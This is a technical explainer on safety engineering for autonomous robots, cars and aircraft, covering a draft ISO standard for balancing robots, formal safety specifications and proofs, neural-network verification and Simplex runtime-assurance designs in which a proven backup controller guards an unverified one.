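Existing safety standards were written for machines other than robots that balance actively. According to BSI's proposal for a new standard, the existing standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots. The standards for industrial robots do not address the risks of moving around, and the standard for personal-care robots does not apply in factories.

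ISO's draft standard *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which will become ISO 25785-1, says a robot has "actively controlled stability" if it needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The draft covers two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It does not cover household robots, exoskeletons, machines that a person steers throughout, or the hazards of carrying dangerous loads such as molten metal. A second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into particular applications.

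In June 2026, ISO 25785-1 was a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning consultation within the committee had begun. Novanta, a supplier that belongs to the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That suggests publication around mid-2028, after a wider round of comments and voting. DIN lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

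According to Novanta, the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. Such a standard could allow either a fixed or an adaptive stop, provided the manufacturer could show that it worked. Agility and Novanta, which both help to draft the text, have practical experience of these robots and a commercial interest in the rules.

### When a fallback has its own preconditions

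Gao and colleagues give an example of a fallback that is safe only under certain conditions. A robot is carrying a mug, and a checker blocks its next movement because it would enter a restricted area. The robot could put the mug down, but only if its arm can safely reach a suitable surface. Before the robot continues, something or someone must check that the area is clear, the mug is stable and the task is still possible. If any of these checks fails, the robot may need help or have to give up the task.

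A rule such as "if blocked, put down the load" is fixed, but the robot must still sense its surroundings to follow it. If it uses the same camera to check for restricted areas and to find a table for the load, an outdated image can cause both the check and the fallback to fail.

Gao and colleagues suggest a "fallback ladder", which prioritises responses that do not rely on failed components. A robot might modify its movement, slow down under control, brake or cut the power. Even cutting the power, the simplest of these actions, has preconditions. It may make an arm drop its load or a walking robot fall, so engineers have to analyse each machine before deciding where its ladder should end.

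The timing of a stop also matters. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping midway through a physical action can create risks of its own, and recommends approving the robot's exits in advance, then, at random points, withdrawing its permission to act and checking its behaviour against the plan. In the mug example, such a test might interrupt the robot while its arm is between two tables.

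### Simplicity against coverage

Supporters of fixed responses can point to failure rates. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens emergency stop in which two monitored switches cut a machine's power. The switches have an estimated dangerous failure rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one in 690 million hours. Nobody has established a comparable figure for the G1's balancing software.

Getting such evidence for an adaptive response takes extensive testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a taxi misreads fewer than 1 per cent of situations, engineers would need about 300 independent trials without an error. For the 0.09 per cent limit at *p* = 0.99, they would need more than 3,000. The trials would have to include the faults that trigger the fallback, and engineers might have to repeat many of them after a software update.

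A network that is accurate on a test set may still fail often in use. Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether the G1 could stop safely, and they argue that identifying more than 99 per cent of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2, one of the standard reliability levels for safety functions. At the setting they cite, the network also classified 38 per cent of safe states as unsafe. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the first paper, later wrote that such a monitor does not by itself provide the evidence needed for certification. Their view is more convincing, because accuracy on simulated states from one task does not show how many dangerous failures would occur per hour of use.

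Engineers can also make a fixed response safer by changing the surroundings. Agility has kept its deployed Digit robots behind physical barriers, so a robot that falls is less likely to land on someone. In the model, a barrier reduces the harm from the wrong action without requiring the robot to recognise anything. A robotaxi company has fewer such options because it cannot fence off a public road.

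The failure rate for the two switches measures how reliably they cut the power, not whether cutting it is the right response. It usually is for an arm bolted to the floor, but with a walking robot it may cause the accident. A fixed response that is wrong for a situation will be wrong every time that situation occurs, however reliably the hardware carries it out, whereas an adaptive response has a chance of being right.

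Designers can add exceptions to a fixed rule, but combinations of conditions multiply quickly, and designers can cover only those they have thought of. An adaptive system may find a good response to a combination that nobody anticipated. Only trials with real faults and surprises can show whether it does so often enough.

The disagreement is hardest to settle for situations that neither side has tested. Relying on a fixed stop means assuming that stopping is a reasonable default when nobody knows what is happening, which is plausible for a slow shuttle in a town but clearly false for an aircraft in flight. An adaptive response is safe only if the machine chooses well in unfamiliar conditions, and this is least certain when it has also lost some of its sensors.

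### Adapting within a fixed envelope

Engineers can also let the machine decide within a fixed envelope, a set of limits on what it may do, as Autoland does when it chooses an airport. For example, the taxi might choose between stopping and moving to the shoulder, but it could move only at walking pace and across no more than one lane. A separate checker can enforce these limits while the taxi drives.

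The envelope helps mainly by making errors less harmful. Suppose it reduces the harm from a wrong move in situation A from 100 to 20, because the motorcyclist has time to avoid the taxi, but moving slowly raises the harm from a correct move in B from 1 to 2. At *p* = 0.9, adapting is then safer than the fixed response if *e* is below about 4.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent without the envelope. Engineers would need far fewer trials to show that *e* is below the higher limit.

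The limits themselves are fixed, though, and they can be wrong for a situation their designers did not foresee. Walking pace is dangerous if the lorry behind is approaching fast. Wider limits would let the taxi get out of the way, but would also allow more harmful mistakes. If engineers keep narrowing the limits, they end up with a fixed response.

For walking robots, Sun and colleagues propose using an adaptive response to prepare for a fixed one. If the robot could not stop safely from its current state, a recovery controller would first move it to a state where it could, and the standard stop would follow. Beside the conveyor, this might mean drawing the arms back before moving to the standing pose. The recovery controller could adapt its movements to the surroundings, while engineers would still know which stop came next. Sun and colleagues have not yet built such a controller, and it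 would work only if the robot had enough time and space to reach a state where it could stop safely.

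## How is safe behaviour specified and proved in advance?

Engineers have to state exactly which limits a machine must respect before they can show that it will. They also need more than testing, because serious accidents are rare. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, put the rate of fatal accidents in human driving at about one per million hours. Showing by driving alone that an automated car is a thousand times safer would take around a billion hours, or 30 billion miles. The researchers wanted to prove part of a car's safety mathematically instead.

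### Turning a rule into a formula

"Do not hit anything" is too vague to prove. Engineers can make it precise in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about quantities that change over time. As Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, explain, each formula compares quantities with thresholds and combines the results using words such as "and", "not", "always" and "until". The symbol for "always" is G, short for "globally". A rule that a car must keep a safe distance from the car ahead throughout a trip of *T* seconds becomes:

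G[0, *T*] ( *gap*(*t*) − *d*(*t*) ≥ 0 )

Here *d*(*t*) is the distance the car needs at time *t*, and *gap*(*t*) is the distance it has. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) measures the gap along the lane, from the front of one car to the rear of the other, so the value makes sense on a bend.

A formula of this kind has a robustness value as well as a true-or-false answer. For the safe-distance rule, robustness is the smallest value of *gap*(*t*) − *d*(*t*) during the trip. If the car's smallest margin over the safe distance was 3 metres, its robustness is 3. If it was 2 metres too close at its worst moment, its robustness is −2. Robustness measures how badly the car broke the rule but not for how long, so being 2 metres too close for a tenth of a second gives the same value as being that close for ten seconds.

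The same language can set a deadline for a fallback, such as requiring the car to be stationary within ten seconds of any fault.

### A safe following distance

The formula still needs a value for *d*(*t*). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues provide one in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that they derived from the legal duty of care. They assume a worst case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car accelerates until it responds, and then brakes only as hard as the rules require. The safe distance is how far the rear car travels before stopping, minus how far the front car travels:

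*d* = *v*₁ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*₁ + *a*ρ)² / 2*b*₁ − *v*₂² / 2*b*₂

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *v*₁ | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| *v*₂ | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| *a* | Hardest acceleration of the rear car while it responds | 2 m/s² |
| *b*₁ | Weakest braking of the rear car after it responds | 4 m/s² |
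| *b*₂ | Hardest braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

In the example, the rear car travels 10.25 metres in its response time and reaches 21 m/s. It needs another 55.1 metres to stop, making 65.4 in total. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is about 40 metres. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers:

| Changed assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
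| The rear car takes 1 s to respond | 56.5 m |
| The rear car may brake at only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| The rear car always brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

A wrong assumption can therefore be dangerous. Suppose engineers set the distance at 22 metres because they expect braking of 6 m/s², but the car manages only 4. In the worst case, it hits the stationary car in front at about 12 m/s, or 27 mph. More cautious values reduce this risk but leave longer gaps, which slow traffic and make other drivers more likely to cut in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because these values determine what every driver may assume about the others.

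No car can guarantee a safe distance by itself, because another car may pull in just ahead of it. The model therefore adds a "proper response". Once the gap becomes too short, the rear car has its response time to react and must then brake at *b*₁ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that it never hits the car in front is by induction. The rear car starts at a safe distance, which is defined so that it can avoid a collision by responding properly from the first moment the gap becomes too short. Afterwards it is either at a safe distance again or standing still, and the argument repeats. If several cars are nearby, the car calculates the acceleration limit for each one and obeys the strictest.

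*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) identifies the model's main benefit as letting the car check a condition now instead of having to answer a question about the future. This requires assumptions about other vehicles, so the model guarantees only that a car will not cause an accident, not that it will never be in one. A car boxed in on a motorway, for example, cannot avoid a neighbouring car that swerves into it. Researchers still use the model. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) keeps the same response time, acceleration and braking limits.

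### Computing every reachable state

Once engineers have a specification, they need to show that a model of the machine satisfies it. Tumova and colleagues note that this problem is undecidable in general for signal temporal logic, which means no algorithm can solve it for every model and formula. In practice, engineers use methods that work for some models and return "unknown" for others.

Reachability analysis follows all the possible behaviours of a model at once. The software starts with a set of states, such as every combination of position and speed a car might have. It calculates which states the model could reach from these in a short time step, allowing for every permitted disturbance, and encloses them in a simple shape. If the shape contains no unsafe state, the software moves on to the next time step. If no shape contains an unsafe state, the model is safe for the period covered.

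Suppose a car is somewhere between 0 and 1 metre along a road, travelling at a constant speed between 19 and 21 m/s. After one second it is between 19 and 22 metres along, and after five seconds between 95 and 106, so the range of possible positions has grown from 1 metre to 11. The shapes used to enclose the possible positions have to be slightly too large so that they miss nothing, and this excess usually builds up too. Eventually, the shape may include a crash that the model could never reach.

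Yang, Islam and colleagues add in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* that the number of regions to explore tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables. A car model with position and speed has two variables, while a drone model may have twelve.

### Finding a barrier

A barrier certificate is a function *B* that assigns a number to each state, and it lets engineers prove safety without calculating the machine's path through time. They must show that *B* is positive in every unsafe state, is zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases as the machine moves, under any permitted disturbance. If the machine also jumps between modes, such as driving and braking, a jump must not take *B* from zero or below to above zero. *B* then stays at or below zero, so the machine can never reach an unsafe state, however long it runs.

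Take a car that must stop before a line 50 metres ahead and brakes at 4 m/s². If *s* is the distance it has covered and *v* is its speed, a suitable function is:

*B* = *s* + *v*²/8 − 50

The term *v*²/8 is the distance the car still needs to stop, so *B* is positive if the car would come to rest past the line. At 20 m/s and 50 metres from the line, *B* is zero. As the car brakes, *s* rises as fast as *v*²/8 falls, so *B* stays at zero and the car stops on the line. If the road is wet and the car brakes at only 3 m/s², *B* rises at a rate of *v*/4 and the certificate no longer holds.

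For harder problems, engineers choose a general form for *B*, usually a polynomial, and have software search for coefficients that meet the conditions. Yang and colleagues did this for a water tank and for a car that obeys stop signs. The search program can return wrong answers because of rounding and other numerical problems, so they used the logic solver Z3 to look for any state that broke a condition. If the search fails, the machine may still be safe, since a different form of *B* might have worked. A related tool, the control barrier function, lets a machine enforce a similar condition while it runs.

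### Machine-checked proofs

Engineers can also write out a proof and have a computer check each step. They first write a hybrid program, a model that combines the controller's separate decisions with equations for continuous motion. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) modelled Responsibility-Sensitive Safety this way and proved part of it in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for such programs. In their model, the rear car may choose any acceleration within its limits while the gap is safe, and must brake when it is not.

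Strauss and Mitsch's proof rests on an invariant, a condition that stays true each time the controller decides and the cars move. The condition is that the rear car's stopping point under its weakest permitted braking is never beyond the front car's stopping point under its hardest braking. The proof covers every controller that follows the rules, including any not yet written. They then derived specific controllers and translated them into Python with a verified compiler, so that the guarantee also applied to the code.

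Such care is useful because people overlook cases. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the original distance formula can miss a collision that happens while both vehicles are still braking. For example, a car travelling at 30 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 56 metres, while a lorry ahead of it travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at only 2 m/s² stops in 100 metres. If response time is ignored, the formula gives a safe distance of zero because the car's stopping distance is shorter than the lorry's. But the gap shrinks by more than 8 metres before their speeds match, so a car following 5 metres behind would hit the lorry.

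The 2017 proof covers only cases where the rear car's weakest braking is weaker than the front car's hardest, but this assumption appears only in the middle of the proof, not in the stated result. Strauss and Mitsch list the same inequality among the preconditions of their theorem, so anyone applying the theorem to a lorry with poor brakes can see that the inequality does not hold. Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover such vehicles.

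*A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, by Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center, gives a more general proof of this kind, written in the proof checker PVS (Prototype Verification System). It covers designs in which a monitor switches from an untrusted advanced controller to a trusted backup. The theorem uses three conditions. *S* is the safety requirement. *M* is the condition the monitor checks, and the advanced controller may continue while it holds. *G* must hold when the backup takes over. Because the monitor takes samples, *M* may have been false for a short time before the monitor detects it.

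To use the theorem, engineers prove three statements about their own machine. First, *S* is true at the start, and so is either *M* or *G*. Second, from any safe state, the advanced controller keeps *S* true for as long as the monitor lets it run, and if *M* has become false by the end of that run, *G* is true. Third, from any state in which *G* is true, the backup keeps *S* true however long it runs. PVS has already checked that these statements together make the whole system safe.

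Slagel and colleagues applied this to a vehicle that starts from rest and must stop before a wall. Suppose the wall is 50 metres away and the vehicle can accelerate or brake at up to 4 m/s². *G* requires the vehicle to be in the first 25 metres and moving no faster than 14.1 m/s. From there, the backup needs at most 25 metres to stop. By working through the proof, they also found how often the monitor has to check, which with these figures is at least every 3.5 seconds. In that time, a vehicle accelerating from rest at 4 m/s² reaches 14.1 m/s and covers 25 metres, which puts it at the edge of *G*.

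The advanced controller in this example could be a neural network that nobody has analysed, because the proof uses only its maximum acceleration. Something other than the network, such as a limit in the motor, has to guarantee that maximum.

*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a second paper by Slagel, White and colleagues, covers drones, including one that moves sideways to let an oncoming aircraft pass. The proof again limits the time between samples, which must be shorter than the time the drone needs to move sideways by the required separation. For a separation of 100 metres and an acceleration of 2 m/s², that time is 10 seconds.

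### Proving things about neural networks

Engineers can treat a neural network as a black box only if something trusted can override it. Otherwise, they have to prove properties of the network itself. The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, to advise an aircraft how to turn when another is nearby. Each network takes five numbers describing the two aircraft and scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. A typical property to prove is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

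A verifier has to cover all possible inputs, whereas testing can only sample them. Each neuron in these networks has two cases: it outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. With 300 neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. Verifiers therefore take a range of inputs, calculate the range of values each neuron could produce, and check whether the range of final outputs satisfies the property. If the result is inconclusive, they divide the problem and try again.

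A network with two neurons shows why dividing the inputs helps. Its output is max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1), where *x* is between 0 and 2, and the output must never be negative. The first neuron produces a value between 0 and 2 and the second a value between 0 and 1, so the simplest calculation puts the output between −1 and 2, which does not rule out a negative output. Splitting the inputs at *x* = 1 does. In the lower half, the second neuron is always 0, so the output cannot be negative. In the upper half, the first neuron produces at least 1 and the second at most 1, so the output cannot be negative there either.

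Early verification of the ACAS Xu properties took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition of an annual competition between verifiers, in which each of the 186 ACAS Xu problems had a limit of 116 seconds. Other problems involved much larger networks, including an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Verifiers can have bugs, so the organisers included problems with hidden counterexamples to catch tools that "proved" false statements. They deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and awarded 10 for a right one.

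A network can satisfy such a property and still steer a machine into danger over several decisions. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared tools that combine network verification with reachability analysis of the whole control loop. In one problem, a network controls a car that starts 79 to 100 metres behind another. One tool, CORA, proved in about three seconds that the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the front car begins to brake. The front car brakes at only about 2 m/s², far more gently than in an emergency. CORA also verified a drone model with twelve variables, which took 33 seconds.

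Another problem, based on a system related to ACAS Xu, used networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. Sasaki and colleagues tested four initial rates of descent. If the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, CORA proved the two slower descents safe and found a near collision in each of the two faster ones. If the pilot always chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closest to the other one, only the slowest descent was safe. The networks were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the assumption about the pilot.

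Some small networks are still hard to verify. CORA failed to verify a spacecraft-docking controller with two layers of 256 neurons because the calculated set of reachable states grew too large to be useful, even though simulated flights looked stable. Training can greatly affect verification time, so a company that plans to verify a controller has a reason to choose its training method with that in mind. For a robot steering round an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network trained in the standard way and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained to tolerate uncertain inputs.

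### What the model leaves out

All of these proofs are about a model, and a real road may not match it. Koopman and colleagues list ways in which the assumptions behind a safe distance can fail. A falling boulder may stop the front car faster than any brakes could, or a lorry may spill slime eels and make the road slippery. Ordinary differences in grip also affect how well each car can brake. For two cars at 25 m/s, they calculated safe distances from 1.4 metres to 727 metres, with the longest for a rear car on ice and a front car with excellent grip.

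A following distance long enough to be safe everywhere would be impractically long on a dry road. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small parts, such as flat dry motorway or icy hill, and proving a safe distance for each. This makes the proofs more useful, but the car may misidentify which part it is in, so safety depends heavily on sensing.

Yang and colleagues assume reliable hardware, but a fallback often starts because hardware has failed. A taxi that has lost a lidar may take longer to notice that the car ahead is braking. If its response time doubles to one second, the 40-metre gap in the first example is 16 metres too short. Engineers would need to repeat the proof for each fault they want it to cover.

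Perception is harder to specify than motion. A formula can define a gap of 40 metres, but nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Researchers therefore tend to prove narrower properties. In one of the 2025 competition problems, a verifier had to show that a network would still detect an object after small changes to a particular image. Such a proof does not cover a different pedestrian in different light. In another problem, one network generated road images with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier had to determine whether a second network would estimate that distance correctly. That proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

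Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose validating perception statistically rather than proving it correct. They argue that with independent sensing systems, about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough, far fewer than a billion. This depends on the systems rarely failing together. Koopman and colleagues point out that sensor failures can be correlated and that any run of measurements has some chance of being badly wrong.

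No one can prove that a list of hazards is complete. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues criticise testing based on lists of scenarios because a car that passes may fail in a situation that is not on the list. Their model formalises five rules, which cover hitting someone from behind, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and avoiding accidents where possible. These rules apply to far more situations than a list of scenarios does, but people still wrote them, and a proof cannot show that five rules are enough.

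The best reply to these objections is that a proof makes its assumptions explicit, so a machine can check them while it operates. Strauss and Mitsch used their proof to generate monitors that compare the cars' actual motion with what the model allows. Suppose the front car in the first example brakes at 10 m/s², but the model allows at most 8. The 40-metre gap is then 5 metres too short, and a rear car that brakes at the minimum of 4 m/s² could hit the front car at about 6 m/s. If a monitor detects the violation within the response time, the rear car can avoid the collision by braking slightly harder, at 4.4 m/s².

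Other assumptions are harder to monitor. A car's braking ability may be unknown until it brakes, so Koopman and colleagues suggest testing the brakes occasionally during a trip. Some hazards do not appear among the assumptions. The Waymo car that drove into floodwater in April 2026 could have kept a safe distance from other traffic, and a monitor based only on the following-distance proof would have raised no alarm until the water changed how the car moved.

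## How can a proven backup guard an unproven controller?

The software that drives a taxi through a city is too complex for the proofs described so far, but a program that only brakes in a straight line is simple enough. In runtime assurance, the arrangement that the NASA theorem covers, the complex program drives and the simple one takes over to prevent harm. The proof then only has to cover the simple program and the logic that decides when to switch.

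### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, began as a way to upgrade control and radar systems safely while they ran. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a plant whose manager turned down a promising improvement because the last change to the control code had halted production. The usual safeguard, running the software on several computers and taking a majority vote, was little help with upgrades. If engineers upgraded one computer out of three, the other two outvoted it, and if they upgraded two, those two outvoted the old version even when a bug made them wrong.

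Sha and colleagues instead let the old and new programs behave differently, as long as both met the same safety requirements. They demonstrated the idea on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller has to keep balanced upright. They invited the audience to change the new controller while it ran and insert any bug they liked. According to the researchers, these changes could improve the pendulum's control but could not make it worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues later applied the design to a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing, in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998).

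*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes the three parts of a Simplex system. The advanced controller normally runs the machine and may include neural networks that nobody can fully verify. The backup controller is simpler and is proven to keep the machine safe, but only if it takes over inside its recoverable region, the set of states from which it can still do so. The decision module monitors the machine and switches to the backup when the machine is about to leave that region.

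The decision module only has to check whether the backup could rescue the machine after a command, not whether the command is a good one. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains this by comparison with sorting a list. A simple program can check that a list is in order before anyone uses it, and call a slower, proven sorting program if it is not. There is often no such check for a steering command, so the module gives it "the benefit of doubt" if the backup could still rescue the machine afterwards.

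Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example in service. Its main flight-control software is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. A second controller uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. While the main controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions the older laws can handle.

The backup also needs protection from the controller it guards. If the advanced controller got stuck in a loop and used all the processor's time, a proven braking program on the same processor might never run. Sha therefore requires proof that the complex software cannot corrupt the backup and that the backup will always run on time. Giving the backup a higher priority on the processor is one way to ensure that it runs on time.

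### When a car must switch

Suppose an advanced controller is driving a car towards a wall, and the backup can only brake. If the car is travelling at speed *v* and decelerates at *b*, it needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop. The recoverable region is every combination of speed and distance in which the wall is at least that far away. At 15 m/s, braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 18.75 metres.

Switching at 18.75 metres would be too late, because the decision module checks the car only at intervals. Between checks, the advanced controller may accelerate. If the interval is Δ and the acceleration is *a*, the car travels *v*Δ + ½*a*Δ² before the next check and is then moving at *v* + *a*Δ. The module should therefore allow the next command only if the distance to the wall, *D*, satisfies:

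*v*Δ + ½*a*Δ² + (*v* + *a*Δ)² / 2*b* ≤ *D*

With an interval of 0.1 seconds and an acceleration of 2 m/s², the car travels 1.51 metres and reaches 15.2 m/s. It would then need 19.25 metres to stop, which makes 20.8 metres in total. If the wall is closer than that, the backup has to brake now.

The proof is again by induction. The car starts in the recoverable region, and the module allows a command only if the car will still be in the region when the command ends. When the module refuses a command, the car is still in the region, and braking keeps it there until it stops. As in the NASA theorem on runtime assurance, engineers need to know only how hard the advanced controller can accelerate.

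Checking less often makes the rule more cautious. With half a second between checks, the backup has to take over at 29.1 metres.

For machines that move in more complicated ways, *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues) lists three ways to decide whether to switch to the backup. The module can simulate the next step, or it can calculate every state the machine might reach during that step. It can also shrink the recoverable region by the most the state could change in one step, and switch whenever the machine is outside the smaller region. This last test ignores the command itself, so it can block a harmless one.

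### When the backup shares the fault

Switching at 20.8 metres is proven safe only if the car can brake at 6 m/s². If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it has to switch at about 40 metres. If it starts braking at 20.8 metres on the wet road, it will hit the wall at about 10 m/s, or 22 mph.

Engineers could assume braking of 3 m/s² at all times. At 15 m/s on a dry road, the backup would then take control 19 metres, or more than a second, earlier than necessary. To avoid this, the car has to update its model when the road changes.

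Damage to the machine causes the same problem. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can invalidate the region in which the backup is supposed to work. For example, a pendulum cart with a damaged wheel has more friction than the model allows for. Their design adds a monitor that estimates how far the machine's motion differs from the model. If this estimate passes a threshold, the backup takes over, even if the machine is well inside the recoverable region. The backup can also compensate for a limited amount of damage, and engineers account for that limit when they calculate its recoverable region.

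Wang and colleagues assume that the sensors and actuators still work, so their proof would not cover the taxi with the dead lidar. Suppose the lidar failure makes the taxi overestimate its distance from the wall by 3 metres. The advanced controller, the backup and the decision module all use this wrong distance, so the taxi starts braking when the wall is only 17.8 metres away and hits it at about 3.4 m/s. A separate sensor for the decision module would help, but engineers would have to decide what the taxi does when the two sensors disagree.

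### Needless switching and handing control back

The region that can be proven recoverable tends to be smaller than the actual recoverable region. One cause, as Maderbacher and colleagues explain, is the error that builds up in reachability analysis. The decision module then switches to the backup sooner than safety requires, which reduces the machine's performance.

Doing some of the calculation while the machine runs can reduce this problem. In *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016), Johnson, Bak and colleagues combined advance analysis with fast calculations during operation. For an inverted pendulum, they could verify a region more than twice as large as with an earlier method, and the calculation could run on small embedded processors.

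Maderbacher and colleagues enlarge the region only where the machine needs it. When the decision module blocks a command, their software examines the state the command would have led to. If it can prove that the backup would be safe from there, it adds that state to the region so that the module does not intervene next time. Otherwise, it looks for a short series of commands that would bring the machine back into the region. They tested the method on cases including a simulated self-driving race car.

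In the original Simplex design, the backup stayed in control until a person re-enabled the advanced controller. That is acceptable for a rare fault, but a taxi whose backup intervenes several times a day needs to hand control back automatically. If it does so as soon as the switching rule allows, control can switch rapidly back and forth. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s and is 20.7 metres from the wall, slightly closer than the rule allows. The backup brakes for 0.1 seconds, after which the rule is satisfied and the advanced controller accelerates again. One step later the rule is broken again and the backup brakes a second time, all within 0.3 seconds.

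Phan and colleagues avoid frequent switching between the controllers by making the rule for handing control back stricter than the rule for taking it away. They simulated a small rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the backup takes over if the next step would leave an obstacle less than 0.41 metres away, but it hands control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra distance guarantees several steps without another switch. For two other systems, they simulated the advanced controller a short time ahead and handed control back only if it would not trigger the backup again in that time.

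Neural Simplex also uses the time under the backup to improve the advanced controller, which is a neural network. While the backup is in control, the network keeps producing commands that the machine does not carry out. The software simulates the result of each command, gives the network a large penalty if the command would have taken the machine out of the recoverable region, and adjusts the network accordingly.

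The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated rover trips, which provided about 71,000 opportunities to retrain the network. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without its backup on 1,000 trips. Retraining reduced the number of trips in which it chose an unrecoverable action from 100 to 8, and raised the number in which it reached its target from 865 to 970. Three million extra samples of ordinary training improved the network less than retraining did. However, the obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, and eight unsafe trips in 1,000 would still be too many for a machine without a backup.

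Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its backup can only switch off the insulin pump, not remove insulin the patient has already received, so the decision module must act well before blood sugar becomes dangerously low. When the researchers deliberately undertrained the network, it made an unrecoverable choice in all 1,000 test runs. After 61 retraining updates, it made no such choices.

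The FAA warns of drift in networks that keep learning in service. In this design, drift could make the backup take over more often, but it could not invalidate the safety proof, because the proof does not depend on what the network has learned.

### Checking the backup's plan during operation

For many machines, nobody has been able to build a proven backup. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues remove the need for one in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS* by checking each of the backup's plans while the machine runs.

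At every step, the advanced controller proposes a command, and the backup adds further commands that should bring the machine to safety. For the car near the wall, the plan might be to accelerate for 0.1 seconds, brake to a halt and stay there. The decision module simulates the whole plan. If it is safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the last plan that passed.

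The machine must start with one plan that is safe indefinitely, such as staying parked. The module replaces a stored plan only with another that is safe indefinitely, so the machine always has one available. Either controller can be wrong at any step without making the machine unsafe, provided the module's model is accurate. A module could keep the machine safe by rejecting every new plan, so Sheikhi and colleagues also proved that the advanced controller keeps control throughout if it always leaves a way to safety, the backup always finds one and the module recognises it.

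In one simulation, seven robots started around a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. At the eleventh step, the backup produced a plan in which two robots' paths crossed. The module rejected it, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. In a test with 12 robots, the module used stored commands ten times. All 12 robots reached their targets, and the smallest distance between any two was 1.724 units, just above the required 1.7.

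In more crowded simulations, the robots stayed safe but often made no progress. If any pair was at risk, the module switched every robot to the stored plan, which sent them all out of the circle. The advanced controller then regained control, the robots turned back, and the cycle repeated. Sheikhi and colleagues compare this to a livelock, in which programs keep responding to each other without making progress.

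Switching only some of the robots to the stored plan and checking the combined plan again reduced the problem. Over 20 runs with 12 robots, an average of 99 per cent of the robots reached or nearly reached their targets, compared with 8 per cent when all the robots switched together. With 16 robots, the figures were 59 per cent and zero.

The second study simulated F-16 fighters flying towards the centre of a circle. The backup used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system from the verification competition. The designers of ACAS Xu had mainly studied encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required minimum of 1,500. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft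 at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

Black-Box Simplex also interfered less in the four-aircraft case. Both methods were safe, but the networks kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, far more than necessary. Black-Box Simplex let them fly closer to their intended paths, with a minimum separation of 1,600 feet.

Computing speed could limit this approach. The researchers' laptop could simulate one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time, and the module made a decision every two seconds. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could look only about seven seconds ahead for each between decisions, so a real system would probably need faster software or several processors. Simpler machines are easier to check. For the seven robots, a calculation that allowed for disturbances in their motion took about two milliseconds.

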